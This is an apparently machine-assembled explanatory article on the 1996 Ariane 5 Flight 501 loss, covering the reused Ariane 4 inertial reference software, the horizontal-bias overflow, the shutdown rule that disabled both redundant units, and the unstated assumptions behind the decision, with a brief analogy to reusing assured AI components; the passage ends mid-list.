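# Ariane 5 Flight 501: reused software, unstated assumptions about its environment, and the reuse of assured AI components

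## What was lost on Flight 501, and what had been reused?

Ariane 5 Flight 501 was the first launch of Ariane 5, a European rocket for heavy satellites. It lifted off from Kourou, French Guiana, on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the launch sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded. An independent Inquiry Board traced the loss to software in the unit that measures which way the rocket points and how it moves. That software came from the previous launcher, Ariane 4, where it had never failed in this way. On Ariane 5, one internal number grew larger than the software could handle, and both copies of the unit shut down.

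The unit that failed on Flight 501 had flown many times with a good record, and none of its hardware broke that day, but the rocket around it was different. Anyone who takes an AI model that did well in one job and installs it in another faces a version of the same problem.

### The launcher and its satellites

Ariane 5 was a project of the European Space Agency (ESA) and CNES, the French space agency. Gleick (1996) wrote in *Sometimes a Bug Is More Than a Nuisance* that it took ten years and $7 billion to develop a rocket that could lift two three-ton satellites at a time and win Europe the commercial launch market. On the day of the loss, ESA's *The first Ariane-5 flight did not result in validation* (1996) described a launcher "of an entirely new design", with engines ten times as powerful as those of the Ariane 4 series. ESA had first conceived it as a rocket for astronauts, which FlightGlobal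 (1997) gave as the reason its predicted reliability was 98%, compared with the 96% that Ariane 4 had achieved.

At lift-off, the Vulcain main engine works with two solid-fuel boosters. Engineers count time from H0, the command to ignite the Vulcain. The boosters light and the rocket leaves the ground about seven seconds later.

The first flight was a test, but it carried a real payload, the four satellites of ESA's Cluster mission. They were to study the solar wind, a stream of charged particles from the Sun, and its effect on the Earth's magnetic field. *Years of work go up in smoke*, in Times Higher Education, explained that the mission needed four identical spacecraft because the scientists wanted to examine everything from four different points. One surviving satellite would therefore have been of limited use, but all four were lost. Search teams recovered most of the pieces from the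 swamp and savannah east of the launch pad, and *Ariane-5*, ESA's account of the aftermath by de Dalmau and Gigou, reports that nothing was fit to fly.

The teams had built five units of each of Cluster's 11 experiments, four to fly and one in reserve, according to the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research's *The Aborted Launch of Cluster I*. Engineers began assembling a single stopgap spacecraft from the reserve units, then added three new spacecraft for a full set of four. The rebuilt mission did not launch until the summer of 2000, on two Soyuz rockets.

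### How the rocket steers

Ariane 5 steers by swivelling the nozzles of its boosters and its Vulcain engine. To swivel them correctly, it needs continuous measurements of its orientation and motion, which the inertial reference system (SRI, from the French) provides. The SRI's accelerometers measure changes of speed and its gyroscopes measure turns. Its computer continuously adds these changes up into velocities and angles, without using any measurements of the world outside the rocket. The sensors are "strap-down", meaning that they are fixed to the vehicle and turn with it.

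The SRI keeps a running sum of changes, so it needs an accurate starting point. Before launch, it has to establish which way is down and which way is north. This process, called alignment, works because the rocket is standing still. The only steady force on the accelerometers comes from the rocket's weight on the pad, which gives the vertical, and the only rotation the gyroscopes measure is the Earth's, which gives north. Anything else in the readings must be sensor error, which the alignment function in the SRI software estimates so that the computer can correct for it. The full procedure takes 45 minutes or more.

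The alignment function depends on the rocket staying in a known, fixed place. If the function runs during flight, it treats real movement as sensor error, and its results are meaningless.

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the Inquiry Board's public report, describes the rest of the flight control system as a standard design. The SRI sends its data along a databus, a line that several units share, to the on-board computer (OBC). The OBC runs the flight program and moves the nozzles through valves and hydraulic actuators. Much of the equipment is duplicated, including the OBC and the SRI. The two SRIs have identical hardware and software and run in parallel. One is active and the other is on "hot" stand-by, which means that it does the same work but the OBC steers by the active unit's data. If the active unit fails, the OBC starts steering by the stand-by unit's data at once, as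 long as that unit still works. On Flight 501 the stand-by unit had already stopped, for the same reason as the active one, and the rocket had no other source of correct attitude data.

### What came over from Ariane 4

The "entirely new" launcher depended on its SRI for steering. Lions calls the unit's design "practically the same" as that of a unit then flying on Ariane 4, "particularly as regards the software". Furniss, who covered the inquiry for the magazine *Flight International*, reports that Sextant Avionique manufactured the system and that Ariane 4 had made 57 successful launches with it.

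The programme therefore reused a whole unit, with its sensors, computer, code, and the timing of that code. As on Ariane 4, the alignment function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This was useful on Ariane 4 in case of a late hold in the countdown, but it had no use on Ariane 5, where the project kept it "for commonality reasons".

De Dalmau and Gigou explain that, until Flight 501, the programme had treated each piece of equipment as a single item, including its software. The software appeared only in the equipment's functional specifications, and the project did not study it in the same detail as the rest. Some accounts describe a smaller act of reuse. *Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997), a much-debated article on the programming lessons of the accident, refers to a "horizontal bias module" taken from ten-year-old software. (Horizontal bias is the number that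 grew too large.) This suits the article's argument about what a programmer should write at the head of a routine, but nobody on Ariane 5 picked this routine out of a library and called it from new code. Engineers who order finished equipment don't write that call, so they miss a chance to notice that something does not fit.

Colin O'Halloran, who sat on the Board, gave a slightly different version in an interview for Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020). He said that the SRI was "redeveloped" from the Ariane 4 unit, that the project team saw this as a chance to make it more reliable, and that the developers faithfully reproduced the software to meet the Ariane 4 requirements. His account is hard to reconcile fully with "practically the same", and he was speaking 24 years after the event. The difference probably matters little to the argument, because Ariane 5 received a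 unit designed around the way Ariane 4 flies whether the developers copied the code or rebuilt it to the old requirements.

### Assumptions, preconditions and assurance

An *environment assumption* is a claim about the world outside a component that must be true for the component to work as intended. A pendulum clock that is accurate in a hallway keeps bad time on a ship because its maker assumed, without writing it on the clock, that the case would stand still. The alignment function rests on almost the same assumption. "Environment" here includes heat and vibration, which engineers routinely test for, but also the rocket's flight path, the order of events in the countdown, and how other computers use the component's output.

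A *precondition* is an environment assumption in the form of a condition on the inputs to one piece of software. The square-root key on a pocket calculator gives a proper answer only for zero or a positive number. Trinity College Dublin's *Design by Contract*, a page of teaching notes, writes this condition as x >= 0 at the top of the routine, where anyone using the routine can see it. Turning an assumption about the world into a precondition takes some reasoning. "The rocket will not be moving sideways very fast while alignment runs" has to become "this number will stay below that limit". An engineer can get that step wrong, or get it right for one rocket but have it fail for the next.

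An *assured component* is one for which proof, tests or a record of use support a claim about its behaviour in a stated setting. For example, passing crash tests supports the claim that a child's car seat will protect a child in a car, with a car's belts and at the tested speeds. If a parent bolts the same seat into a motorboat, the crash tests are no longer much of a reason to trust it, even though the seat hasn't changed. The SRI was an assured component in 1996, and much of that assurance came from its 57 flights, all on Ariane 4.

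### What the loss cost

Published figures for the loss range from about $320 million to about $500 million. They differ mostly because they include different things, and few of the publications state what their figure includes.

The figure that looks most careful comes from *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) by Le Lann, a researcher at the French computer science institute INRIA. He gives a loss "in the order of" 1.9 billion francs, which he converts to about 0.37 billion dollars, and a delay of one year. He does not say what the sum includes. FlightGlobal gives nearly the same amount, $366 million, and calls it the loss "of the 501".

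Both figures probably come from ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996), which estimates the financial impact of the failure "through to the end of qualification" at 288 million ECU, the accounting currency that preceded the euro. At that autumn's exchange rates, roughly 1.27 dollars and 6.5 francs to the ECU, this comes to about $366 million, or just under 1.9 billion francs. None of these publications makes the connection, so it is inferred from the arithmetic. If it is right, the $370 million usually quoted now is the cost of getting Ariane 5 ready for service, and is a poor guide to the value of what exploded. The funding plan supports this reading. ESA meant to move funds within the Ariane 5 programmes, add to the development budget, and draw on industry and on the income from a commercial satellite on the third flight. The plan does not mention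 replacement satellites.

The half billion dollars seems to be the price of the satellites, which apparently became the figure for the whole accident as the story was retold. Jézéquel and Meyer took the figure from media reports, which also described the loss as uninsured. Aviation Week's *Ariane 5 Explosion Dooms Science Mission* and Down To Earth's *Satellite smash ups* both give $500 million for the Cluster mission alone, and Gleick calls the satellites "uninsured".

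Furniss reported that the repairs the Board recommended could cost up to $320 million. His article appeared before ESA published its own plan, and the two estimates must cover much of the same work, so adding them would count it twice. FlightGlobal reported two further costs. The recovery programme used $400 million meant for a stronger main engine, and Arianespace, which sells the launches, faced at least $200 million in extra costs because it had to run Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 side by side for longer. No published total covers the rocket, the satellites, the repairs and the delay together.

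### The Inquiry Board and the public evidence

Six days after the explosion, ESA's *Measures taken after first Ariane-5 test flight* (1996) announced an Inquiry Board with access to all the industrial teams and to any documents and hardware it needed. Jacques-Louis Lions, an applied mathematician at the Collège de France, chaired the board. The other eight members came from research institutes, a university, defence agencies and aerospace companies, and the full board represented five countries. It started work on 13 June and reported on 19 July.

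The terms of reference asked the Board to do the following:

- determine the causes of the launch failure;
- investigate whether the qualification and acceptance tests were appropriate in relation to the problem;
- recommend corrective action, both for the causes and for other possible weaknesses of the systems at fault.

The investigators therefore examined both the testing and the software from the start. Assigning blame was not part of their task, and Gleick noted that they chose not to single out any contractor or department.

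The Board had good physical evidence, including the data the rocket had transmitted to the ground and both SRIs, which search teams had recovered from the debris. It also had the code. O'Halloran told Welcome to the Jungle that he and a colleague went to the company that wrote the software, printed the program out and read it. For other matters, the Board relied on the project teams' presentations and documents, and three of the five experts on its Technical Advisory Committee came from ESA, CNES and Aerospatiale, the manufacturer that led the contractors alongside CNES. The Board did not review the whole launcher.

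The public also has only part of what the Board wrote. Lions mentions a second report, for restricted circulation, that documents the findings in greater technical detail, so outside critics have had to argue from the shorter public one. Le Lann, who rejects the Board's diagnosis, concedes in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5* that analyses like his assume that all the causal factors appear in the public report. The missing detail matters little for the sequence of technical events, which the Board confirmed from the memory of the recovered units and reproduced in simulation. It matters more for the reasons behind the design decisions, because the public report covers most of these in a sentence or two and does not name the people who made the decisions.

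## How did one out-of-range number destroy the launcher?

The failure took a little over two seconds, from the first SRI shutdown to the rocket's break-up, but the conditions for it were in place before lift-off. Lions sets out the chain of events backwards, from the wreckage to its cause, but it is easier to follow in chronological order.

### The timeline

Poor visibility paused the countdown seven minutes before H0. H0 came at 09:33:59 local time, three seconds after both SRIs entered flight mode. The alignment function runs for 50 seconds from the start of flight mode, so it was due to stop at H0 + 47 seconds, about 40 seconds after liftoff.

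| Time from H0 | Time from lift-off | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −3 s | −10.5 s | SRIs enter flight mode; the 50 seconds of alignment begin |
| 0 | −7.5 s | Command to ignite the Vulcain engine |
| +7.5 s | 0 | Boosters ignite; lift-off |
| +36.7 s | about 29 s | Stand-by unit (SRI 1) shuts down |
| +36.75 s | about 29 s | Active unit (SRI 2) shuts down and sends diagnostic data |
| +37 to +39 s | about 30 to 32 s | Nozzles swing to their limits; the rocket turns sharply |
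| +39 s | about 32 s | The rocket breaks up; self-destruction follows |
| +47 s | about 40 s | Alignment would have stopped |

These times come from Lions, with two exceptions. The lift-off time comes from ESA's *Flight 501 failure* (1996), published two days after the loss, and the time when alignment ended is calculated.

The rocket flew normally until H0 + 36 seconds, except that from H0 + 22 seconds the hydraulic pressure in the actuators of the main engine's nozzle varied about ten times a second. The Board concluded that this variation did not contribute to the loss, although the nozzles later threw the rocket off course.

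When the active SRI shut down, it put diagnostic data on the databus, and the OBC treated part of it as a measurement of the rocket's attitude. This false measurement showed the rocket pointing well away from its proper direction, so the OBC calculated a large correction for a deviation that did not exist. It swung the nozzles of both boosters as far as they would go, and the Vulcain's nozzle slightly later. O'Halloran, the Board member whom Welcome to the Jungle interviewed, said the diagnostic data was taken for a command to the nozzles. In the Board's account, the OBC calculated the command itself from the false attitude.

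The rocket was then about 3,500 metres up and flying at 857 km/h, according to ESA. At that speed, it can bear only a small angle of attack, which is the angle between the direction it points and the direction it moves through the air. The angle passed 20 degrees, and the force of the air on the side of the rocket pulled the boosters away from the main stage. That broke the electrical links between them. The broken links triggered the self-destruct system, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). The system worked as designed, and the rocket exploded about 4 km up and 1 km from the launch pad.

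### Conflicting times in other accounts

Several accounts give the gap between the two shutdowns as 72 milliseconds, but the Board's findings give it as about 50. Le Lann writes that the stand-by unit stopped "72 ms earlier" than the active one. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) says that the stand-by unit failed "during the previous data cycle (72 ms)", and a reader can easily mistake the length of the cycle for the gap.

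The 72 milliseconds in Lions is the length of one data cycle. The stand-by unit stopped during one cycle and the active unit during the next, which is consistent with a gap of 50 milliseconds. For example, if one cycle runs from 0 to 72 milliseconds and the next from 72 to 144, units that stop at 40 and 90 milliseconds are 50 milliseconds apart and in consecutive cycles. Glinz (2005), in *Fallstudie Ariane 5*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Zurich, also puts the active unit's shutdown at H0 + 36.75 seconds, 0.05 seconds after the stand-by unit's.

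Some accounts also count from the wrong starting point. SIAM News' *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error* puts the end of normal flight at 37 seconds "after liftoff", and Le Lann puts the breakup at 39 seconds after lift-off. Both figures are correct if counted from H0 but about seven seconds too late if counted from lift-off. The SRIs failed with about ten seconds of the alignment period left, so a slightly shorter period would not have saved the flight. Counting from lift-off makes that margin look about seven seconds shorter.

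Lions does not explain why the two units stopped 0.05 seconds apart although they ran the same program. Each unit had its own sensors, and their readings would have differed slightly. If BH grew steadily from lift-off, it would have grown by less than 0.2% of its value in the last 0.05 seconds, so a difference of that size between the two units' values would account for the gap. This is a guess, but it assumes nothing unusual about the hardware.

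### The conversion

The alignment function calculated the horizontal bias (BH) to indicate how precise the alignment was over time. The SRI computer stored BH as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer.

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. Some of its bits hold the digits and others hold an exponent, so it can represent very large and very small values. In the most common 64-bit format, the largest value is around 10^308. A 16-bit signed integer has no exponent, and its 2^16 = 65,536 bit patterns have to cover both negative and positive numbers, so its range is −32,768 to 32,767. Converting 20,000.4 to a 16-bit signed integer loses only the fraction, but 40,000 is too large to represent.

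Engineers can choose how the computer handles a number that doesn't fit. It can drop the surplus bits, which turns 40,000 into −25,536. It can substitute the largest number that fits, 32,767. Or it can signal that the conversion has failed, as the SRI did with an Operand Error. This error raised an exception, which is an interruption of the program's normal course. Glinz points out that Ada, the language of the SRI software, lets programmers write instructions for handling exceptions. The developers had protected comparable conversions in the same part of the code, but not this one, because they had reasoned that BH could not get so large.

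Lions says only that BH, the value that overflowed, is "related to" the rocket's horizontal velocity. Many retellings say that the velocity itself overflowed. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) does so, and also compares the number with the largest *unsigned* 16-bit integer, which would put the limit at 65,535. The rocket's total speed, most of it vertical, was 857 km/h, or about 238 metres per second. Even in centimetres per second this is 23,800, which fits into a 16-bit signed integer, so BH must have been on some other scale or have combined the velocity with something else.

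For this reason, nobody could have seen the danger by reading only the line of code that did the conversion. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations*, a paper on proving programs correct, explains that ruling out an overflow requires finding bounds for the value, and mentions that this is difficult when the value depends on a long history of earlier inputs and outputs. BH seems to be such a value, since the SRI calculated it over time from the motion it measured. Its upper bound depends on how the rocket flies.

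### How far Ariane 4 stayed from the limit

Lions states that horizontal velocity built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4. A small calculation shows how the same program could be safe on Ariane 4 and fail on Ariane 5. It is only an illustration, because the public report does not give the relationship between BH and velocity.

Suppose that BH starts from zero at lift-off and reaches the limit L after 30 seconds on Ariane 5, and that at any moment the value on Ariane 4 is one fifth as large. If BH grows in proportion to time, then t seconds after lift-off it is L × t/30 on Ariane 5 and L × t/150 on Ariane 4. When alignment stops, at 40 seconds, the Ariane 4 value is 40/150 of the limit, or about 27%. If BH grows with the square of time, the Ariane 4 value is L × (t/30)²/5, or about 36% of the limit at 40 seconds.

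| | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 at 30 s | 100% of limit | 100% of limit |
| Ariane 5 at 40 s | 133% | 178% |
| Ariane 4 at 40 s | 27% | 36% |
| Ariane 4 would reach the limit at | 150 s | 67 s |

The exact form of BH's growth makes little difference. Under these assumptions, BH would have to grow faster than the fifth power of time to reach the limit within 40 seconds on Ariane 4. This fits the Board's finding that BH could not reach the limit during alignment on Ariane 4 and that the margin was adequate. The successful flights could therefore reveal little, because on each of them BH would have stayed at around a third of the limit or less and the unprotected conversion would have worked.

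### Why detecting the error made things worse

An Operand Error in the alignment function did not have to affect the steering, because the function had no purpose after lift-off and the SRI's attitude measurements were still good. O'Halloran told Welcome to the Jungle that the error flag "in itself did not cause the failure". Another part of the software checked the flag and treated it as a sign of broken hardware.

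The system specification set out what should follow any exception of any kind:

1. The SRI reports the failure on the databus.
2. It stores the circumstances of the failure in a memory that keeps its contents without power.
3. It shuts its processor down.

The shutdown was irreversible because a restarted unit would have lost its running sum and could not have realigned itself in flight. Lions therefore says it was the decision to stop the processor that "finally proved fatal".

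The rule was reasonable for the faults its designers had in mind. If a memory chip fails at random, any number in that computer may be wrong. A unit that sends plausible but wrong attitudes is more dangerous than one that sends none, so it makes sense to shut it down at once and let the identical backup take over. Lions traces the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. On Flight 501 no chip had failed, and the rule shut down what Lions calls "two still healthy critical units of equipment" because of a number the flight did not need.

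If the software had ignored the error, or had replaced BH with 32,767 and carried on, the SRIs would probably have steered the rocket without trouble. Le Lann contradicts this in one passage, writing that the SRI sends BH to the OBC, where it determines the nozzle commands. If so, a wrong BH could itself have sent the rocket off course. But Lions describes BH as a result internal to alignment, in a module whose results are meaningless after lift-off. The Board could check this against the code, so its description is more reliable.

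The Lions report suggests that the SRIs could have kept sending their best estimates of the attitude. But if the hardware really is broken, the OBC then receives bad data from a unit that would otherwise have shut down, and needs some other way to recognise that the data is bad. Neither continuing nor shutting down is right for every fault. The mistake was to shut down the unit on every exception, including those from a function the flight no longer needed.

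### Why the second unit did not help

The rocket carried two SRIs so that it could survive the failure of one. This works very well against independent faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a random hardware failure during a flight, and that a failure in one unit makes a failure in the other no more likely. The chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. With a third unit, the chance that all three fail would be one in a billion.

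Now suppose that the software also contains a design fault, and that there is a 1 in 100 chance that the flight will produce the conditions that trigger it. Both units run the same software and measure the same motion, so if the fault stops one, it stops the other. The multiplication no longer applies. Write d for the chance that the design fault strikes, h for the chance of a random failure in one unit, and n for the number of units. If the two sorts of fault are independent of each other, then

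chance of losing every unit = d + (1 − d) × hⁿ

This is about 1.1% with one unit, 1.0001% with two, and still 1% with ten, because extra units shrink only the second term. For the BH fault on Ariane 5's normal trajectory, d was practically 1 rather than 1 in 100. Engineers call the loss of redundant units from one shared cause a *common-mode failure*.

The order of the shutdowns did not matter either. If the active unit had stopped first, the OBC could have switched to a unit that was about to fail for the same reason.

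Le Lann argues that the designers relied on two unstated assumptions. The first was that at most one SRI would fail, and the second was that it would fail in a "crash-only" manner, meaning that a unit either works correctly or stops sending anything. The telemetry design seems to rely on the first assumption too. It could send failure details to the ground only from the first SRI to fail, so the investigators had to read the active unit's last data from the recovered unit itself. The failed unit broke the second assumption by sending diagnostic data, which the OBC used.

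The number of units a system needs depends on these assumptions. Le Lann writes f for the number of failures the system must survive. If failed units fall silent, f + 1 units are enough, since any unit still sending data is right. If failed units may send wrong values, the correct units must outnumber them, so the system needs at least 2f + 1. For example, if one of two units fails and they report 5 degrees and 60 degrees, the OBC cannot determine which is wrong. If a third unit also reports 5, the OBC can use the majority value.

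To choose f, Le Lann would have engineers estimate how reliable one unit is, hardware and software together, and how well the system copes with a failure. They would then pick the smallest f for which the chance of more than f failures in a flight is below an agreed limit. With the invented figure of 1 in 1,000 for each unit, the chance that two or more out of three fail is about 3 in a million. The chance that both units in a pair fail is lower, at one in a million, but that figure applies only if failed units stop sending output.

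Lions had described the redundancy on Ariane 5 as "considerable". Le Lann calls it "the weakest type of redundancy that can be imagined", and compares it with the US Space Shuttle's four computers and a fifth carried as a spare. His criticism of how the programme chose the number two seems fair, since the public report contains no calculation to support it. But the number of units does not explain the Flight 501 failure. Le Lann himself says that a larger number of SRIs "would not have helped avoid the 501 failure". Three or even five identical units would all have stopped within a fraction of a second of each other.

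O'Halloran makes a similar concession about the diagnostic data. The OBC should have handled flight data and error messages in separate tasks, but this would not have saved the flight. The OBC would have detected that both SRIs had failed but would still have had no attitude data to steer by, which O'Halloran compares to flying blind. Although the misread data explains why the rocket turned so violently and broke up so soon, the Board judged that the loss of both units had already made the loss of the mission inevitable.

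Le Lann sees two remedies. Engineers can prove that the design contains no faults that would hit every unit, so that identical copies are exposed only to random failures. Or they can use units of different designs, in the hope that a fault in one is absent from another. The second remedy helps less when the mistake lies in what all the designers were told. Le Lann imagines the BH conversion built as a hardware circuit instead of a program, with the same amount of room for the result. Flight 501, he writes, "would have failed as well". A second SRI from another manufacturer would have helped only if its designers had allowed for larger values of BH, or had not let an error in alignment stop the whole unit.

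## Why was the limit left unprotected and out of sight?

Years before Flight 501, while designing the SRI software, the developers identified the BH conversion as one that could stop the computer. They and their partners agreed to leave it unprotected. That decision carried over to Ariane 5, as did a countdown requirement from older rockets that kept the alignment function running in flight.

### Seven variables and a workload target

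A computer that helps steer a rocket has to finish each round of calculations before the next is due, so its designers keep some of its time in reserve. For the SRI, the project set a maximum workload target of 80%. If this target applied to each of the SRI's one-millisecond base periods, the software had to leave 0.2 milliseconds free every period. Every check on a number uses some of the available time. This was the reason given for leaving some conversions unprotected, though Lions reports it only as "stated to the Board".

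The developers checked every operation that could raise an exception to decide which conversions needed protection. They found seven variables that could cause an Operand Error and protected four. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

The Lions report does not say whether BH was left unprotected because it was physically limited or because it had a large margin. A physically limited value cannot exceed a certain size, just as a compass bearing cannot exceed 360 degrees. A value with a large margin could exceed the limit, but nobody expects it to come near. Only the margin argument could have been sound for BH, since a more powerful rocket can always move sideways faster. Project partners at several contractual levels made the decision together, so it was not one programmer's oversight.

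*Bogues de logiciel et bogues de management* (palm123, 2020), an article on the French free-software site LinuxFr, includes a scan of code that may come from the SRI and has circulated for years. The article does not give the scan's origin, so the scan is weak evidence. In it, the program converts the vertical bias to a 32-bit integer, compares it with both 16-bit limits, and substitutes the nearer limit if the value lies outside them. The program converts the horizontal bias (BH) directly to 16 bits, without this check. If the scan is genuine, protecting BH would have taken two comparisons and a little temporary storage.

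In the same lines, the program divides each value by a constant before converting it. One unit of the integer represents that constant amount, so the largest BH that fits is 32,767 times the constant. *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (Garlington, 1997) illustrates this kind of scaling with invented numbers. It spreads a range of −25 to 25 over the 16-bit integers, so an Ariane 4 maximum of 20 becomes 26,214, and a value of 26 would not fit. Whoever picks the constant has to decide how large BH can get, so what looks like a choice of units can contain an assumption about the rocket's flight.

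Some writers question the workload explanation. Le Lann asks why the target was 80% and what anyone had proved that meeting it would achieve. The computer scientist Gérard Berry (1996), in *Logiciels : comment chasser les bugs ?*, a talk to a Paris management seminar, finds it odd that anyone would leave out a check to save time when removing the useless code around it would have saved more.

Berry's objection is stronger against Ariane 5 than against the original decision. On Ariane 4, the alignment function was useful in the last seconds before lift-off, when the SRI was already in flight mode, so the computer presumably had to handle both jobs at once. Stopping alignment at lift-off would not have reduced the workload in those seconds. On Ariane 5, the project could have stopped alignment as soon as flight mode began, which should have left time for a check. The public report gives no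 figure for the workload with all seven variables protected, so outsiders can't tell whether the workload target required leaving some of them unprotected.

### A four-second window in the countdown

The alignment function ran after lift-off because of a requirement more than ten years old. The requirement came from earlier models of Ariane and dealt with a late hold, a pause in the last seconds of the countdown.

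On Ariane 4, the SRI enters flight mode at −9 seconds, and at −5 seconds the launcher starts operations that take several hours to reset. If a hold came between those two moments and alignment had already stopped, the SRI would have to repeat its full alignment of 45 minutes or more, and a short launch window could close in that time. If alignment was still running, the team could restart the countdown without that wait. After −5 seconds, restarting the SRI quickly would gain very little, because resetting the launcher would take hours anyway.

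The function therefore covered about four seconds of the countdown. It ran for 50 seconds because the ground equipment needed that long to resume full control of the launcher after a hold. Lions calls such a hold "rather unlikely" and says the feature was used once, on Flight 33 in 1989. Jézéquel and Meyer explain the feature slightly differently. They say resetting the SRI itself could take several hours, while the Board attributes those hours to the other operations.

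Alignment did not need to continue in flight for this, because a rocket that has left the pad can't go back into a hold. The function kept running because lift-off did not interrupt its 50 seconds. The Board considered this questionable even for a launcher that needed the feature. Berry says the engineers thought it simpler and safer to let the code run than to stop it, and that this was not necessarily a stupid view. A command to stop at lift-off can also go wrong, for example if the computer receives a false lift-off signal. But letting the function run was risky too, because of the SRI's shutdown rule.

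The requirement does not apply to Ariane 5, which has a different preparation sequence. Lions says the function was kept for "commonality reasons", "presumably" because people thought it unwise to make unnecessary changes to software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Berry gives the same motive as a general rule, that nobody changes software that works. Le Lann asks what use debugged software is if it does not do what the new system needs. He also wonders whether the reluctance to change the software meant that it was not modular, so that no single function could be removed safely.

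The rule makes some sense, because any edit can introduce a new fault, and after an edit the earlier flights are weaker evidence about the program. But the project kept the code the same while changing the motion it would measure, which was a bigger change for BH than most edits would have been.

### What the partners wrote down

To see the danger, an engineer needed to know both how large BH could get before the conversion failed and how Ariane 5 would fly. The people who had worked on the SRI software knew about the conversion, and the Ariane 5 project had the trajectory. The SRI specification was the obvious place to bring these together, because it is where the supplier learns what the unit must do and the customer learns what it can do.

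The SRI's specification did not declare any operating restrictions that followed from the way the developers had built the software. The partners had also jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory data out of the SRI's requirements and specification. The Lions report treats this omission as more important than the lack of trajectory data in the analysis of the seven variables. The omission was also the main reason no test of the SRI used the new trajectory.

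The Board does not explain why the partners agreed to this. Garlington, who worked on flight-control software for military aircraft, thinks this suggests they assumed the two rockets had similar flight profiles. They may also have thought of the SRI as a finished product that needed no new flight data, even though its job was to measure the trajectory.

In a 1998 commentary for the University of Bielefeld, Peter Ladkin concludes that the fault was a requirements error. The developers wrote the program to Ariane 4 requirements. Nobody carried the limit on BH into the Ariane 5 requirements, although other Ariane 5 requirements described a flight that would exceed it. A programmer who followed the SRI's own specification perfectly would have produced the same failure.

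Le Lann reaches a similar conclusion by separating two kinds of variable. A private variable, such as a loop counter, belongs entirely to one program, so the programmer can work out its range by reading the code. An external variable, such as horizontal velocity, comes from outside the computer. Physics determines its range and the range of anything calculated from it, including BH. Under Le Lann's method, someone would have had to list these variables and ask a flight engineer for their ranges on Ariane 5. The partners did discuss the conversion and agree on it, so Le Lann slightly overstates the case when he says the designers silently assumed that BH would fit into 16 bits. But there is no sign that anyone turned the agreement into a requirement that a later project would have to check.

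It is harder to say how much of the reasoning behind the agreement was written down. The Board found no reference to a justification directly in the source code. It also found that the amount of documentation had "essentially obscured, though not deliberately" the assumption from any external review. Jézéquel and Meyer take this to mean that an obscure part of a mission document stated that BH had to fit into 16 bits. Garlington objects, correctly, that the Board's wording leaves open whether any document stated this clearly. He also points out that the Board was writing about the reasons for leaving the conversion unprotected, not a requirement on the size of BH. The Board's recommendations mention "justification documents", so the programme had documents of that kind, but the public report does not quote one about BH.

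### Three senses of "implicit"

An assumption can be implicit because nobody analysed it, because somebody analysed it but did not record it, or because somebody recorded it where no reviewer would find it. The first case requires a calculation. In the second, the people who did the analysis have to write it down before they leave. In the third, reviewers need a way to find the record. The table sorts the Board's findings about the BH decision into these three cases.

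| What the Board found | In what sense implicit |
|---|---|
| The designers had not analysed or fully understood what values BH could take after lift-off | Never analysed |
| There was no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables | Never analysed |
| Reviewers did not realise what could follow from running alignment in flight | Never analysed |
| The SRI specification declared no operating restrictions | Analysed but not recorded |
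| The partners left the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the SRI specification | Analysed but not recorded |
| The project kept the alignment function running "for commonality reasons" | Analysed but not recorded |
| The partners agreed to leave three variables unprotected, but the documentation obscured the assumption and the code did not justify it | Recorded where no reviewer would find it |

Some of these placements are debatable. The missing restrictions count as analysed because the developers had studied the conversion and knew that it could fail. The trajectory does too, because the Ariane 5 project had worked it out for other purposes. The commonality decision is in the same group because the Board wrote "presumably" when it gave the reason, which suggests that it had not found a written one. The last row depends on the ambiguity that Garlington noticed. If no document set out the assumption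 about BH, it was never recorded.

The Board recommended a review of all the flight software and asked the reviewers to identify the "implicit" assumptions made by the code "and its justification documents". A document that explains why a conversion is safe can therefore also contain an unstated assumption, such as which rocket the author had in mind.

### Was the analysis right for Ariane 4?

The Board found that BH could not reach the limit while alignment ran on Ariane 4. It also found that, when the designers decided against protection, they had not analysed or fully understood what values BH might take if alignment ran after lift-off. Jézéquel and Meyer give a common account, that the analysis of BH was right for Ariane 4's trajectory but did not hold for Ariane 5's. This account fits the Board's first finding but not its second.

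Both findings can be true, because one is about how Ariane 4 flies and the other is about what the designers had worked out. A driver who takes a van under a low bridge without checking the clearance may get through with half a metre to spare, but he still has no measurement to use when he comes back with a taller van.

The designers must have had some grounds for their decision, since the Board mentions "further reasoning". They may have been thinking mainly of the rocket on the pad, where, as Berry notes, the horizontal velocity is very low. Or they may have known that a rocket climbs steeply at first and judged, without calculating it, that the horizontal velocity would stay low. The Board's wording, "not analysed or fully understood", allows for a partial analysis. Someone may also have done a proper calculation and the record was lost, but the Board had extensive documentation and found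 no evidence of one.

A sound analysis for Ariane 4 would have included a maximum value for BH. If that value was, say, a third of the limit, a careful reviewer on Ariane 5 who knew that horizontal velocity would build up five times faster could have found the problem by a single multiplication. Without such an analysis, the reviewer would have found only a statement that the margin was large, with no figure to recalculate for Ariane 5.

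Jézéquel and Meyer defend the developers by arguing that anyone who has proved that a condition cannot happen need not check for it. That principle is reasonable, but the public report describes no proof about BH. The University of Bielefeld commentary makes a weaker claim, that the developers rejected the check for Ariane 4 "with reason". The decision was safe for Ariane 4, but the Board's findings do not support the claim that the analysis behind it was right.

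### De Florio's classification

De Florio (2016), in *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance*, uses Flight 501 as an example of an "assumption failure", a clash between what the designers took to be true and what is true where the software runs. He describes three hazards, which he calls syndromes:

- **Horning syndrome:** the designers do not consider that the physical environment may change and produce conditions they did not anticipate. The name comes from the computer scientist James Horning, who called this the most often overlooked risk in software engineering.
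- **Hidden Intelligence syndrome:** the designers conceal or discard important knowledge in order to hide complexity.
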